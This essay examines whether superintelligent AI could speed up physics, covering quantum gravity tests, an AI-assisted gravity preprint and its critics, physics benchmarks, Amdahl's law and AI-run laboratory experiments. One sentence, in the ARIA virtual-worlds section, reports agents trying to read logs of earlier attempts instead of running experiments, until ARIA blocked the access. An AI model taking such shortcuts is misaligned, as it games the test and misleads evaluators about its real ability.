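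Kevin Goldstein, a theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand, expects the world's best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. He still thinks a unified theory is very unlikely to come soon, and says the biggest obstacle is that the relevant energies are inaccessible, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*.

### Photons from a distant burst

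A few proposed effects depend on the ratio itself instead of its square, and they can build up over a long journey. In the 1990s some theorists suggested that spacetime has a grainy structure that slows energetic light slightly:

$$v\approx c\left(1-\frac{E}{E_P}\right).$$

In 1998 Giovanni Amelino-Camelia, John Ellis and colleagues pointed out that gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant galaxies, could test this.

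In May 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst whose light had travelled for about seven billion years. One of its photons had an energy of 31 GeV. The formula predicts that this photon should have travelled slower than low-energy light by 2.5 parts in $10^{18}$ and, allowing for the expansion of the universe, arrived 1.1 seconds late. It arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, so the formula is wrong unless the photon left before the rest of the burst. In 2024 the LHAASO observatory in China used a much brighter burst to show that any such slowing is at least ten times weaker than the formula predicts.

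So physicists did get evidence about the Planck scale through better reasoning, by recognizing that the bursts could serve as a natural experiment. But if the slowing depends on $(E/E_P)^2$, the delay for the 2009 photon is only a few billionths of a billionth of a second, far too short to detect. Theories that keep special relativity exact, including the usual forms of string theory, predict no delay at all. The bursts are therefore evidence against only one group of proposals.

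### What a candidate has to get right

With so little to measure, physicists compare candidate theories by whether they are consistent, both internally and with theories already tested. A candidate has to reproduce general relativity for large objects and ordinary quantum theory where gravity is weak. *String theory*, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings, meets this requirement because it contains a graviton, and gravitons lead to Einstein's equations at low energies. *Loop quantum gravity*, which builds space out of discrete pieces, has not been shown to meet it, and its supporters regard this as one of their main open problems.

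Another target is the entropy of a black hole. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out in the 1970s that it should be

$$S=\frac{c^3A}{4G\hbar},$$

where $A$ is the area of the horizon. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, $S$ is about $10^{77}$. A complete theory should be able to count those arrangements and get the same answer, including the 4.

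In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to calculate the entropy of a special class of charged black holes in five dimensions, and got the expected value, one quarter of the horizon area in Planck units. Loop quantum gravity also makes the entropy proportional to the area, but in the standard calculation theorists have to set a free constant to get the factor of one quarter. The string theory result is better evidence because it didn't require adjusting a constant to fit. If a wrong theory with nothing to adjust would give the right number one time in 50, a match supports the theory with a likelihood ratio of 50, but the ratio is only 1 if a wrong theory has a constant that can be set to give any number.

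Ashoke Sen found a finer test. The formula for black hole entropy has a small correction proportional to the logarithm of the horizon's area. The correction's coefficient depends only on the particles that exist at low energies, so any correct theory must reproduce it, whatever happens at the Planck scale. In 2012 Sen reported that for ordinary uncharged black holes, the coefficient he calculated seemed to disagree with the one from loop quantum gravity.

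But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. A black hole as heavy as the Sun should glow at about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, which is too faint to detect against the 2.7-degree radiation left over from the early universe. These tests therefore compare a candidate with what physicists expect from combining quantum mechanics and general relativity where both should hold. That expectation is well founded but could be wrong.

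### Deriving strings from a few assumptions

The most ambitious consistency arguments try to show that only one theory is possible. In 2025 Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and colleagues derived the way strings scatter without assuming that strings exist. They worked with *amplitudes*, numbers whose squares give the probabilities of the outcomes of a collision. For the simplest strings the amplitude is

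$$A(s,t)=\frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)},$$

where $s$ is the square of the collision energy in suitable units, $t$ depends on the angle, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to all numbers. It becomes infinite at $s=0,1,2,\dots$, and each of these values marks a particle that the collision can produce. For particles that scatter at right angles, the amplitude shrinks roughly as $2^{-s}$. At ten times the basic string energy, $s$ is 100 and the amplitude is about $10^{-30}$.

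Cheung, Remmen and colleagues assumed that the amplitude has this kind of very rapid fall at high energies and that it is zero in as few places as possible. They considered only weak interactions, where one can ignore the more elaborate corrections. The evenly spaced series of particles and the formula both follow from these assumptions.

One should be at least as confident in the conclusion of a derivation like this as in its assumptions taken together. Someone who gives the rapid fall a 60 percent chance, and the other conditions a 50 percent chance if the fall is real, should give string-like scattering at least a 30 percent chance. No collision has tested the assumptions at the relevant energies, and some rival approaches predict that gravity behaves differently there. The argument also doesn't show which of the enormous number of solutions that string theory seems to have describes our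 world.

### A preprint written with GPT-6 Astra

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), a proposal that starts from general relativity itself and tries to turn it into a quantum theory without the infinities. According to Rzeczpospolita, he credits a detailed collaboration with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens. Exame (2026) reports that in such work he chooses the question and the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and recheck the arguments.

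In outline, the method has five steps:

1. Take a *causal diamond*, the region of spacetime between two events. It contains everything that can receive a signal from the first event and send one to the second. Its edges are two *null cones*, one made of light spreading from the first event and one of light converging on the second. They meet at a surface called the corner.
2. Solve Einstein's *constraints*, the equations that limit which starting conditions are allowed. On a null cone they reduce to a simple equation along each ray of light. What remains free is the gravitational waves that cross the cone and some data at the corner.
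3. Replace these free quantities with quantum ones by the standard recipe.
4. Define a clock by how far light travels to reach the corner. Gravitational waves distort the bundle of rays, and a distorted bundle takes longer to reach a given area. An upper limit on the clock therefore limits the waves that the diamond can hold.
5. Join neighbouring diamonds by matching their edges and summing over the quantum states there.

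Chandrasekaran claims that a diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent states and that its area comes in discrete steps. He also claims to recover the Bekenstein-Hawking entropy, Sen's coefficient, and Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

His main example of a finite result is a pair of gravitons that appears and disappears on a null cone. The amplitude is

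$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-2ik/s}}{k^2},\qquad s=\frac{A}{4G\hbar},$$

in units where $c=1$. Here $s$ is a measure of the corner's area $A$, and larger values of $k$ stand for shorter wavelengths. The exponential always has size 1, so the sum can't exceed $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$, which is about 1.64. The usual method expands everything in powers of $G$ before adding up the wavelengths. The exponential then contributes a term proportional to $k$, which cancels one of the factors below the line and leaves $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, and that sum grows forever. In this example, the infinity comes from doing two steps in the wrong order.

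The arithmetic is right, but the example is simpler than the problem it illustrates. Chandrasekaran chose the phase $e^{-2ik/s}$ for this example, and he does not calculate how gravitons scatter off one another, which is where the known infinities arise. He also gives a general argument that the sums in step 5 are always finite. It relies on an inequality that holds in any quantum theory whose evolution in time preserves total probability, so it is only as strong as the case that his theory evolves this way.

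The theory describes space without matter. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that a footnote in the preprint describes one step, about the states inside a diamond, as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved. It also notes that the preprint offers nothing measurable at present. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer likewise complained about the lack of testable hypotheses. Even if every claim holds up, existing data don't favor the theory over a rival with the same low-energy limit.

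### Oppenheim's and Woit's objections

The most detailed criticism so far comes from Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, who works on a rival theory. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that the constraints become solvable on null cones but objects to the next step, turning the classical theory into a quantum one. This step is ambiguous because the order of multiplication matters in quantum theory but not in classical theory. For example, if $x$ is position and $p$ is momentum, the classical quantity $x^2p^2$ can become $xp^2x$ or the average of $x^2p^2$ and $p^2x^2$, which differ by $\hbar^2$. Solving the constraints before applying quantum rules may also give a different theory from solving them afterward, and he says the preprint doesn't include a check for this.

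Oppenheim suggests three tests for any candidate, and argues that this one fails them all:

- It should get the black hole entropy by counting microscopic states. He says that the preprint uses an older, indirect argument, and that the proof that a diamond has finitely many states assumes what it sets out to show.
- It should have general relativity's symmetry, so that physical results do not depend on the choice of coordinates. He says that the preprint imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
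- It should reduce to general relativity for large objects. He says that the argument for this relies on a *Hamiltonian*, the operator that drives change in time, which the preprint never constructs.

The last objection also affects the finite sums, because without that operator it is unclear whether the theory has the evolution those sums need. Other specialists can check each objection against the text, so the objections are stronger evidence than the review he had a group of Claude agents do. The agents listed 21 known obstacles to this approach and judged the preprint on each. They found that it solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention seven. He admits he has not checked all of their work. The count also treats obstacles of very different importance as equal.

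Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory, dismissed the preprint as "worthless slop" in replies to comments under his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. When a reader objected that it seemed clearly written, he answered that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. That record is a reasonable basis for a prior. If none of 5,000 such claims held up, it is reasonable to give the next one a probability of about 1 in 5,000 before reading it. But Woit offered no technical objection, so his verdict adds little to what physicists already knew about the field's record.

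A third physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was less critical. He called the preprint an interesting project containing what would once have been years of work, and said that before AI it would have drawn less excitement and milder criticism. It has not yet been peer reviewed. On present evidence, it is a research programme with several unproved steps, and an AI model made it much faster to write down.

### Physics problems with checkable answers

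AI has done much better on physics problems that are essentially mathematical. One example concerns *gluons*, the particles that carry the strong force. A gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, called plus and minus. Physicists generally assumed that the simplest amplitudes with one minus gluon and the rest plus were zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that they are not zero for special arrangements of the momenta, and gave a formula for any number of gluons.

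Those arrangements require momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no detector will ever record one. The result doesn't need a measurement, because it follows from an accepted theory and other physicists can check it with pen and paper. Latent Space reports that ChatGPT proved the formula with a technique the physicists didn't know. They then asked it to do the same for gravitons, and it produced 110 pages of calculations in about a day. A paper on the graviton case followed in March.

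Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist who is spending a year at OpenAI, took on an older problem. To calculate what the strong force does, physicists replace continuous space with a grid of points a distance $a$ apart. On the grid, a particle's momentum $p$ enters the equations as

$$\frac{\sin(pa)}{a},$$

which is zero at $p=0$, as it should be, and again at $p=\pi/a$. The second zero behaves like an extra particle. In four dimensions the number of particles rises from 1 to $2^4=16$. The copies come in left-handed and right-handed versions, which is fatal for the weak force, because it acts only on left-handed particles. Martin Lüscher found a way round this around 1999 for the simplest kind of force. Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, extended it with Astra, which wrote much of the proof and checked parts of it in Lean. *A Note On Lattice Definition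 of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) says that Craig's construction is general enough to cover the Standard Model. It remains to show what happens as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and the method may be too cumbersome for practical calculations.

Even a computer-checked proof can leave the physical question open. OpenAI announced a Lean proof of the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory, a simplified version of the theory of the strong force. The accompanying paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, which the Clay Institute's prize also requires. OpenAI described another of its manuscripts as proving the existence of a unified completion of the Standard Model. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the manuscript's theory has no Higgs field and so can't describe the particles we observe.

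### How well AI does physicists' calculations

The set of 50 unpublished problems that Suvrat Raju helped to assemble comes closer to measuring returns to intelligence than the mathematical announcements of 2026 do. Outsiders chose the problems, every model attempted the same ones, and the organisers reported the failures. Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике*. The differences roughly measure what better reasoning adds when the physics is fixed, though the models had different computing budgets.

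The models did almost as well without web access. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which presents the test, takes this as a sign that the models have memorised much of the literature. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second edition because the contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could.

Older tests had made AI look much worse at physics, and a group led from Yale found that this was mostly due to faults in the tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six widely used benchmarks had marked wrong. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the official answer was $\sqrt6P/18$, which is equal. Only 12 of 250 answers were genuine physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*.

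GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected score on the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam was 79 percent, up from 47, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all the dropped questions, dropping them would account for the whole rise. For four of the six tests, the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed every time, so they could catch flaws that had lowered its score but not flaws that had raised it.

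The result for CritPt, a set of research-level problems, is stronger. The published score was 32 percent on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues worked out their own solutions to 56 of them, and the model scored 83 percent on those with the original wording. The other 14 may be harder, but that could not explain most of the gap.

AI does far less well when it has to carry out a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gives agents 56 tasks based on the research of 42 physicists, from reading the literature to writing the paper. The best of 26 combinations of model and software passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 percent. Reviewers blamed loose reasoning and weak expert judgement more than gaps in knowledge. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim gives the example of a published physics paper that took its main idea from GPT-5. He found that the paper addressed a question settled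 35 years earlier and got the answer wrong.

### Working out a theory and testing it

Vishnu Jejjala, a colleague of Goldstein's, explains that quantum gravity differs from these successes because physicists have no agreed statement to prove and must first choose the right principles. With Yang-Mills theory, the target was fixed and a computer could check each line. Better reasoning could still help a good deal in quantum gravity, depending on the question.

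| Question | What settles it | What better reasoning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is a candidate consistent, and does it reduce to general relativity? | Calculation or proof | Settle it, if the proof is within reach |
| Do two candidates differ anywhere we could measure? | Calculation | Settle it in many cases |
| Which candidate does nature follow? | Measurement | Rule out inconsistent candidates and suggest experiments |

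Suppose a physicist gives each of four candidate theories a probability of 20 percent, and the remaining 20 percent to theories that nobody has thought of. A superintelligence then proves that two of the four are inconsistent. The probability of each remaining candidate rises to 33 percent, and so does the combined probability of the unknown theories. To get much further without data, the superintelligence would have to prove that every alternative is inconsistent, including those nobody has thought of. Cheung and Remmen attempt something like this, but arguments like theirs have to assume general principles that only experiments can confirm.

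The second question in the table may be the most productive to pursue. In Oppenheim's theory, gravity is not quantum, and spacetime fluctuates at random. He and his colleagues showed that in such a theory, the longer heavy objects can stay in a superposition of two places, the more an object's weight must fluctuate. Physicists can measure both effects in the laboratory, so they can constrain the theory from two sides at energies far below the Planck energy. Other physicists have proposed testing whether gravity alone can put two tiny masses into a shared quantum state, as it should if gravitons exist. Neither experiment would distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity, but either could show whether gravity needs a quantum theory.

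## Estimating how fast missing data can be obtained

The main reply to the argument from missing data is that a better reasoner can collect new data, as the laboratory tests of gravity illustrate. It may choose more informative experiments, run them faster, or find a cheaper experiment that answers the same question. The time this saves depends mainly on how much of the work is waiting.

### The speed-up formula

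Suppose that a project takes ten years, and that the researchers spend six of them running experiments and four thinking, calculating and writing. A reasoner that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so the project would go only 1.67 times faster. In general, if a share $f$ of the time goes to steps that thought cannot shorten, and everything else goes $k$ times faster, the speed-up is

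$$S=\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/k}.$$

However large $k$ becomes, $S$ stays below $1/f$. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. Thinking ten times faster speeds up the ten-year project by a factor of 1.56, and thinking a thousand times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.67. If experiments take up 90 percent of the time, the limit is 1.11.

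The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but a better reasoner may also need fewer or shorter experiments. If it needs only a share $r$ of the original experimental time, the limit rises to $1/(rf)$.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Limit with the same experiments | With half the experimental time | With a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 2.2 | 11.1 |

Once thinking is fast, then, almost all further gains have to come from reducing $r$.

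Human checking can also become the slow step. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to pick a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models drafted it in hours, but people took weeks to check the calculations.

### Choosing experiments by what they will reveal

Suppose a dairy knows that one of its eight milk tanks is contaminated, and each laboratory test takes a week. Testing one tank at a time could take seven weeks. If the dairy instead tests a mixture of samples from four tanks, the result will narrow the search to four tanks. Repeating this with half of the remaining tanks narrows it to two and then one, so the dairy can find the contaminated tank in three weeks.

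The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty on average:

$$G=H_{\text{before}}-\sum_o P(o)\,H_{\text{after }o},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits and $P(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$. The dairy starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. Testing a single tank removes 0.54 bits on average, because the likely answer, "not this one", rules out so little. Testing a mixture from four tanks removes a full bit.

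Better planning also saves time. The dairy can send three mixtures in the same week: one from tanks 1 to 4, one from tanks 1, 2, 5 and 6, and one from tanks 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each tank would produce a different pattern of results, so the dairy would have its answer after one week instead of three.

No reasoner can guarantee finding the right one of eight equally likely hypotheses with fewer than three yes-or-no tests, because two tests have only four possible patterns of results. Choosing tests well saves more as the number of hypotheses grows. A thousand hypotheses need ten well-chosen tests, compared with up to 999 if they are checked one at a time. Errors raise the minimum number of tests. If each test is right only 90 percent of the time, it supplies at most 0.53 bits of information, so removing 3 bits of uncertainty takes at least six tests.

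The dairy can mix its samples however it likes, but physicists often have no experiment that distinguishes so well between their theories. If all the candidate theories predict the same result for every feasible experiment, as most theories of quantum gravity do, the expected gain from each experiment is zero, and there is no reason to choose one over another.

### Experiments in invented worlds

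ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tested whether AI systems can choose experiments well. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules, unlike any on Earth, and between three and six fictitious instruments. An AI system called Albert made initial observations and then repeated a cycle for up to 24 hours, in which one agent proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiment.

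Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. It found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds with either model.

ARIA scored Albert generously, counting the best of three runs and not penalising wrong guesses at the rules. The worlds were also completely observable, whereas physicists often have to infer things they cannot see. In some early runs, agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA blocked their access.

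*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) more directly measured the value of choosing experiments. It used 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as a force that keeps reversing direction or invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. In each round, a model placed test particles, received noisy measurements of their motion, and could propose a law. It passed if its final law predicted new paths accurately and its explanation was correct. In a second version, the test particles were placed at random, and the model only analysed the results.

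The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 percent of the worlds when it had one attempt and half of them when it had five. It and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones. Choosing the experiments made little difference for the weaker open models. GPT-5.5 was ahead when it had few rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after four. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers.

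They attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one case, a model failed to detect a force that changed with time because it had measured at too few moments. Expected information gain can't correct this kind of mistake, because the calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. If none of them includes a changing force, the calculation gives no reason to measure more often. Both tests used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones might do better.

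### Experiments on real equipment

At Yale, Logan Wright's group studies how differently shaped laser pulses affect a rubidium atom. A computer controls every input and records every output, so an AI system that works only with language and code can run the experiment. Claude sets the pulses and collects the data, and people can send suggestions from a phone. According to The News International, this setup produces as much in one night as a week of human work.

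If a 40-hour week's work is done in a 12-hour night, about 3.3 times as much gets done per hour. Some of the gain comes from working faster and some from not stopping to eat or sleep, and none of it requires choosing better experiments. Wright's approach also works only with equipment that a computer can fully control.

QuEra, which builds quantum computers, uses lasers that have to stay at an extremely precise frequency, and a disturbance can shift them away from it. iXBT reports that four specialists had spent three weeks writing a program that could handle only the faults they foresaw. The company then let Claude experiment, partly overnight, on a test laser that researchers had deliberately put out of adjustment. Engineers turned what Claude learned into an ordinary control program, which restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, usually in under six seconds, while a specialist needs five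 to ten minutes. These figures come from QuEra and cover one part of a quantum computer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, gave AI agents more freedom. The agents controlled an optical setup in which over two million adjustable pixels shaped a laser beam, a sheet scattered the light, and a camera recorded it. They first reproduced a published experiment in about six hours, including 1,025 measurements. They then took about three hours to test a theoretical prediction about light whose waves are only partly in step. For the last study, the researchers gave them only a broad theme, optical computing for AI. After 21 hours, the agents had found and tested a way to multiply pairs of inputs using scattered light.

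Yang and colleagues call this a previously unreported physical mechanism. The basic mathematics is familiar, since a camera records the square of a light wave, and $(a+b)^2$ contains the product $2ab$. Using that product for computing is the main novelty. But the agents chose their own question and tested their answer on real equipment within a day, which was possible because each measurement took seconds. If each had taken a week, the reproduction alone would have taken almost twenty years.

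Experiments are harder to automate than proofs because no program can certify the answer. Reed, Daly and colleagues point out in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) that agents must deal with noise, approximate models and quirks of the apparatus that nobody has told them about. Anthropic reports that when protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs until researchers corrected it. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), an agent carried out three diamond-sensor experiments lasting 6 to 22 hours, but later needed advice about a calibration error in one of them.

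### When simulation can replace measurement

A computer simulation can sometimes supply the missing data much faster than an experiment, if the equations are known and can be solved accurately. For example, engineers calculate how Jupiter's gravity will deflect a spacecraft instead of launching test probes to find out.

Chemists also know their equations, but the cost of solving them grows explosively. In quantum theory, the electrons in a molecule share a single *wavefunction*, which depends on the positions of all of them at once. Recording it on a grid with 10 points in each direction takes about

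$$10^{3N}$$

numbers for $N$ electrons. Caffeine has 102 electrons, so its wavefunction takes $10^{306}$ numbers. Symmetry reduces this a great deal but still leaves far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most chemists therefore use *density functional theory*, which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. An exact version exists, but nobody knows its formula, and the approximations can be badly wrong. The standard ones give about half the measured value for silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. In a 2023 essay on computational chemistry, titotal argued that a superintelligence would face the same explosive growth in computation and would still need laboratories.

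He is right about exact solutions, but "too costly" often means that known methods need too much computing. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a particle physics calculation that seemed to require too much computing. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude did it within a month. A better approximation for electrons would likewise replace many measurements. But there is probably no fast method that is exact for every molecule and material. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to calculate the exact formula would also solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

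If the equations are unknown, a simulation can only work out the consequences of a guess. A perfect simulation of the solar system using Newton's laws would not have shown the extra 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit turns. Astronomers could find this discrepancy only by comparing the calculation with telescope observations. Similarly, a simulation of proton collisions based on the Standard Model will never produce a particle that the Standard Model lacks. The physicist writing for Science 2.0 says that neither AI nor a theorist with a pencil can settle a question about nature by calculation alone, which is correct when the equations are unknown.

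### Inventing a different experiment

Better reasoning can also change the instruments used to collect data. Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments* summarises a September 2026 review in *Nature* of programs that select an experiment's parts and the connections between them. People still choose the question, the constraints and the measure of success. According to Quanta Magazine, one program, PyTheus, represents optical experiments as networks of points and lines. It found a simpler way to entangle two photons that have never interacted, and physicists in Nanjing later built the experiment.

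Rana Adhikari, a physicist who works on the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, also used software to look for better designs. One design adds a ring three kilometres long in which light circulates before it leaves the detector. He estimated that it could have made LIGO 10 to 15 percent more sensitive from the start. A detector that can pick up sources that much farther away covers a third to a half more space, so it would record as many events in a little over two years as the original does in three years.

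A small experiment can sometimes provide some of the same information as a large one. In 2023, physicists at the JILA institute in Colorado used an apparatus that fits in one room to set the tightest limit yet on how far off-centre the electron's charge could be. Undiscovered heavy particles could shift the charge, and in some theories the result rules out particles too heavy for the LHC to make. The experiment can't replace a collider, because many possible particles would not shift the charge at all.

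### Instruments that take decades

For much of fundamental physics, new data will still come from very large projects. The dates below are the projects' own, and such dates often slip.

| Instrument | What it measures | Approximate cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid space telescope | Shapes and distances of over a billion galaxies | €1.4 billion | Six years from 2024 |
| Vera C. Rubin Observatory, Chile | Repeated images of the southern sky | $800 million | Ten-year survey, after first images in 2025 |
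| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | Neutrinos and possible proton decay | 65 billion yen | From 2028 |
| High-Luminosity LHC | Pairs of Higgs bosons and other rare collisions | 1 billion Swiss francs | From 2030 into the early 2040s |
| Future Circular Collider, first stage | Higgs and Z bosons, very precisely | 15 billion Swiss francs | From the late 2040s |

The Future Circular Collider is CERN's proposal for a ring 91 kilometres around. It would first collide electrons with their antiparticles. Proton collisions, at about six times the LHC's energy, would begin only in the 2070s and would still reach less than one part in $10^{14}$ of the Planck energy.

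CERN expects to spend about 12 of the next 20 years building the first stage. If a superintelligence finished the design and persuaded every government tomorrow, the project would be at most 1.67 times as fast, and data would arrive around 2039. To get data sooner, the superintelligence would have to find a faster way to dig tunnels and make magnets, or a way to do without them.

Nobody can hurry some events. Many theories that unify the forces predict that protons eventually decay. If a proton lives for $\tau$ years on average, the chance that at least one of $N$ protons decays within $t$ years is

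$$1-e^{-Nt/\tau}.$$

The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors 22,500 tonnes of water, which contain about $7.5\times10^{33}$ protons. If $\tau$ is $10^{35}$ years, it would need 40 years for a 95 percent chance of at least one decay. Hyper-Kamiokande will monitor over eight times as much water and would need about five years. Both figures assume that the detector identifies every decay, but Super-Kamiokande would identify only about 40 percent of the most studied kind. Perfect analysis could therefore shorten the wait by a factor of 2.5 at most, and shortening it further would require more water.

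In cosmology, some of the data don't exist. Only five independent numbers describe the broadest pattern in the radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists want to know the typical size of such patterns, but estimating its square from five random values leaves an uncertainty of $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 63 percent. Better telescopes can't reduce this uncertainty, because we have only one sky to observe.

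### Whether skill needs practice in the world

Another argument is that a reasoner must do a great many experiments to become good at choosing and running them. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a general version of this argument against the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at everything by improving themselves inside a data centre. He argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. For most work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares learning from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

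Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed argues that simulated practice doesn't help much either, because designers can't score a task they don't yet understand. In a market, success also depends on preferences that people reveal only when they buy something. Reed admits that part of his case is a guess.

His point about markets hardly applies to physics, where an experiment's success depends on nature. His point about missing records applies better, since the foaming samples at Genentech are the sort of thing a person learns about at the bench. But the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues built had laws that no textbook describes, and Claude worked out many of them after only a few rounds of experiments. At QuEra, it practiced overnight on a real laser. Where a computer can control the equipment and mistakes have minor consequences, practice may take only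 days, and every copy of the system can use what one copy has learned. Practice takes much longer where each attempt requires a new collider.

Amodei expects that over time, intelligence "increasingly routes around" such constraints. He argues that AI should do the biologist's whole job, including inventing new ways to measure, in reply to biologists, who often say that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a measuring tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. In terms of the formula, he expects $r$ to keep falling.

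Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives some evidence for this from his own company. Between 22 and 35 percent of the proteins Claude designed bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. A laboratory would therefore have to test about three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten. But better reasoning can also create more work for laboratories. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, an AI system at Chalmers University in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids, and its makers chose hypotheses about only five of those amino acids for testing.

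Plasma accelerators may offer particle physics a way around its bottleneck. In 2007, physicists at the SLAC laboratory in California sent electrons with an energy of 42 GeV through 85 centimetres of plasma, a gas of charged particles, and some came out with about twice that energy. The laboratory's conventional accelerator had needed three kilometres to bring them to 42 GeV. Nobody has yet used plasma to produce a beam dense and uniform enough for a large collider. A better reasoner might work out how, but it would have to test its designs on real beams, and a collider would then have to run for years to record enough rare collisions.
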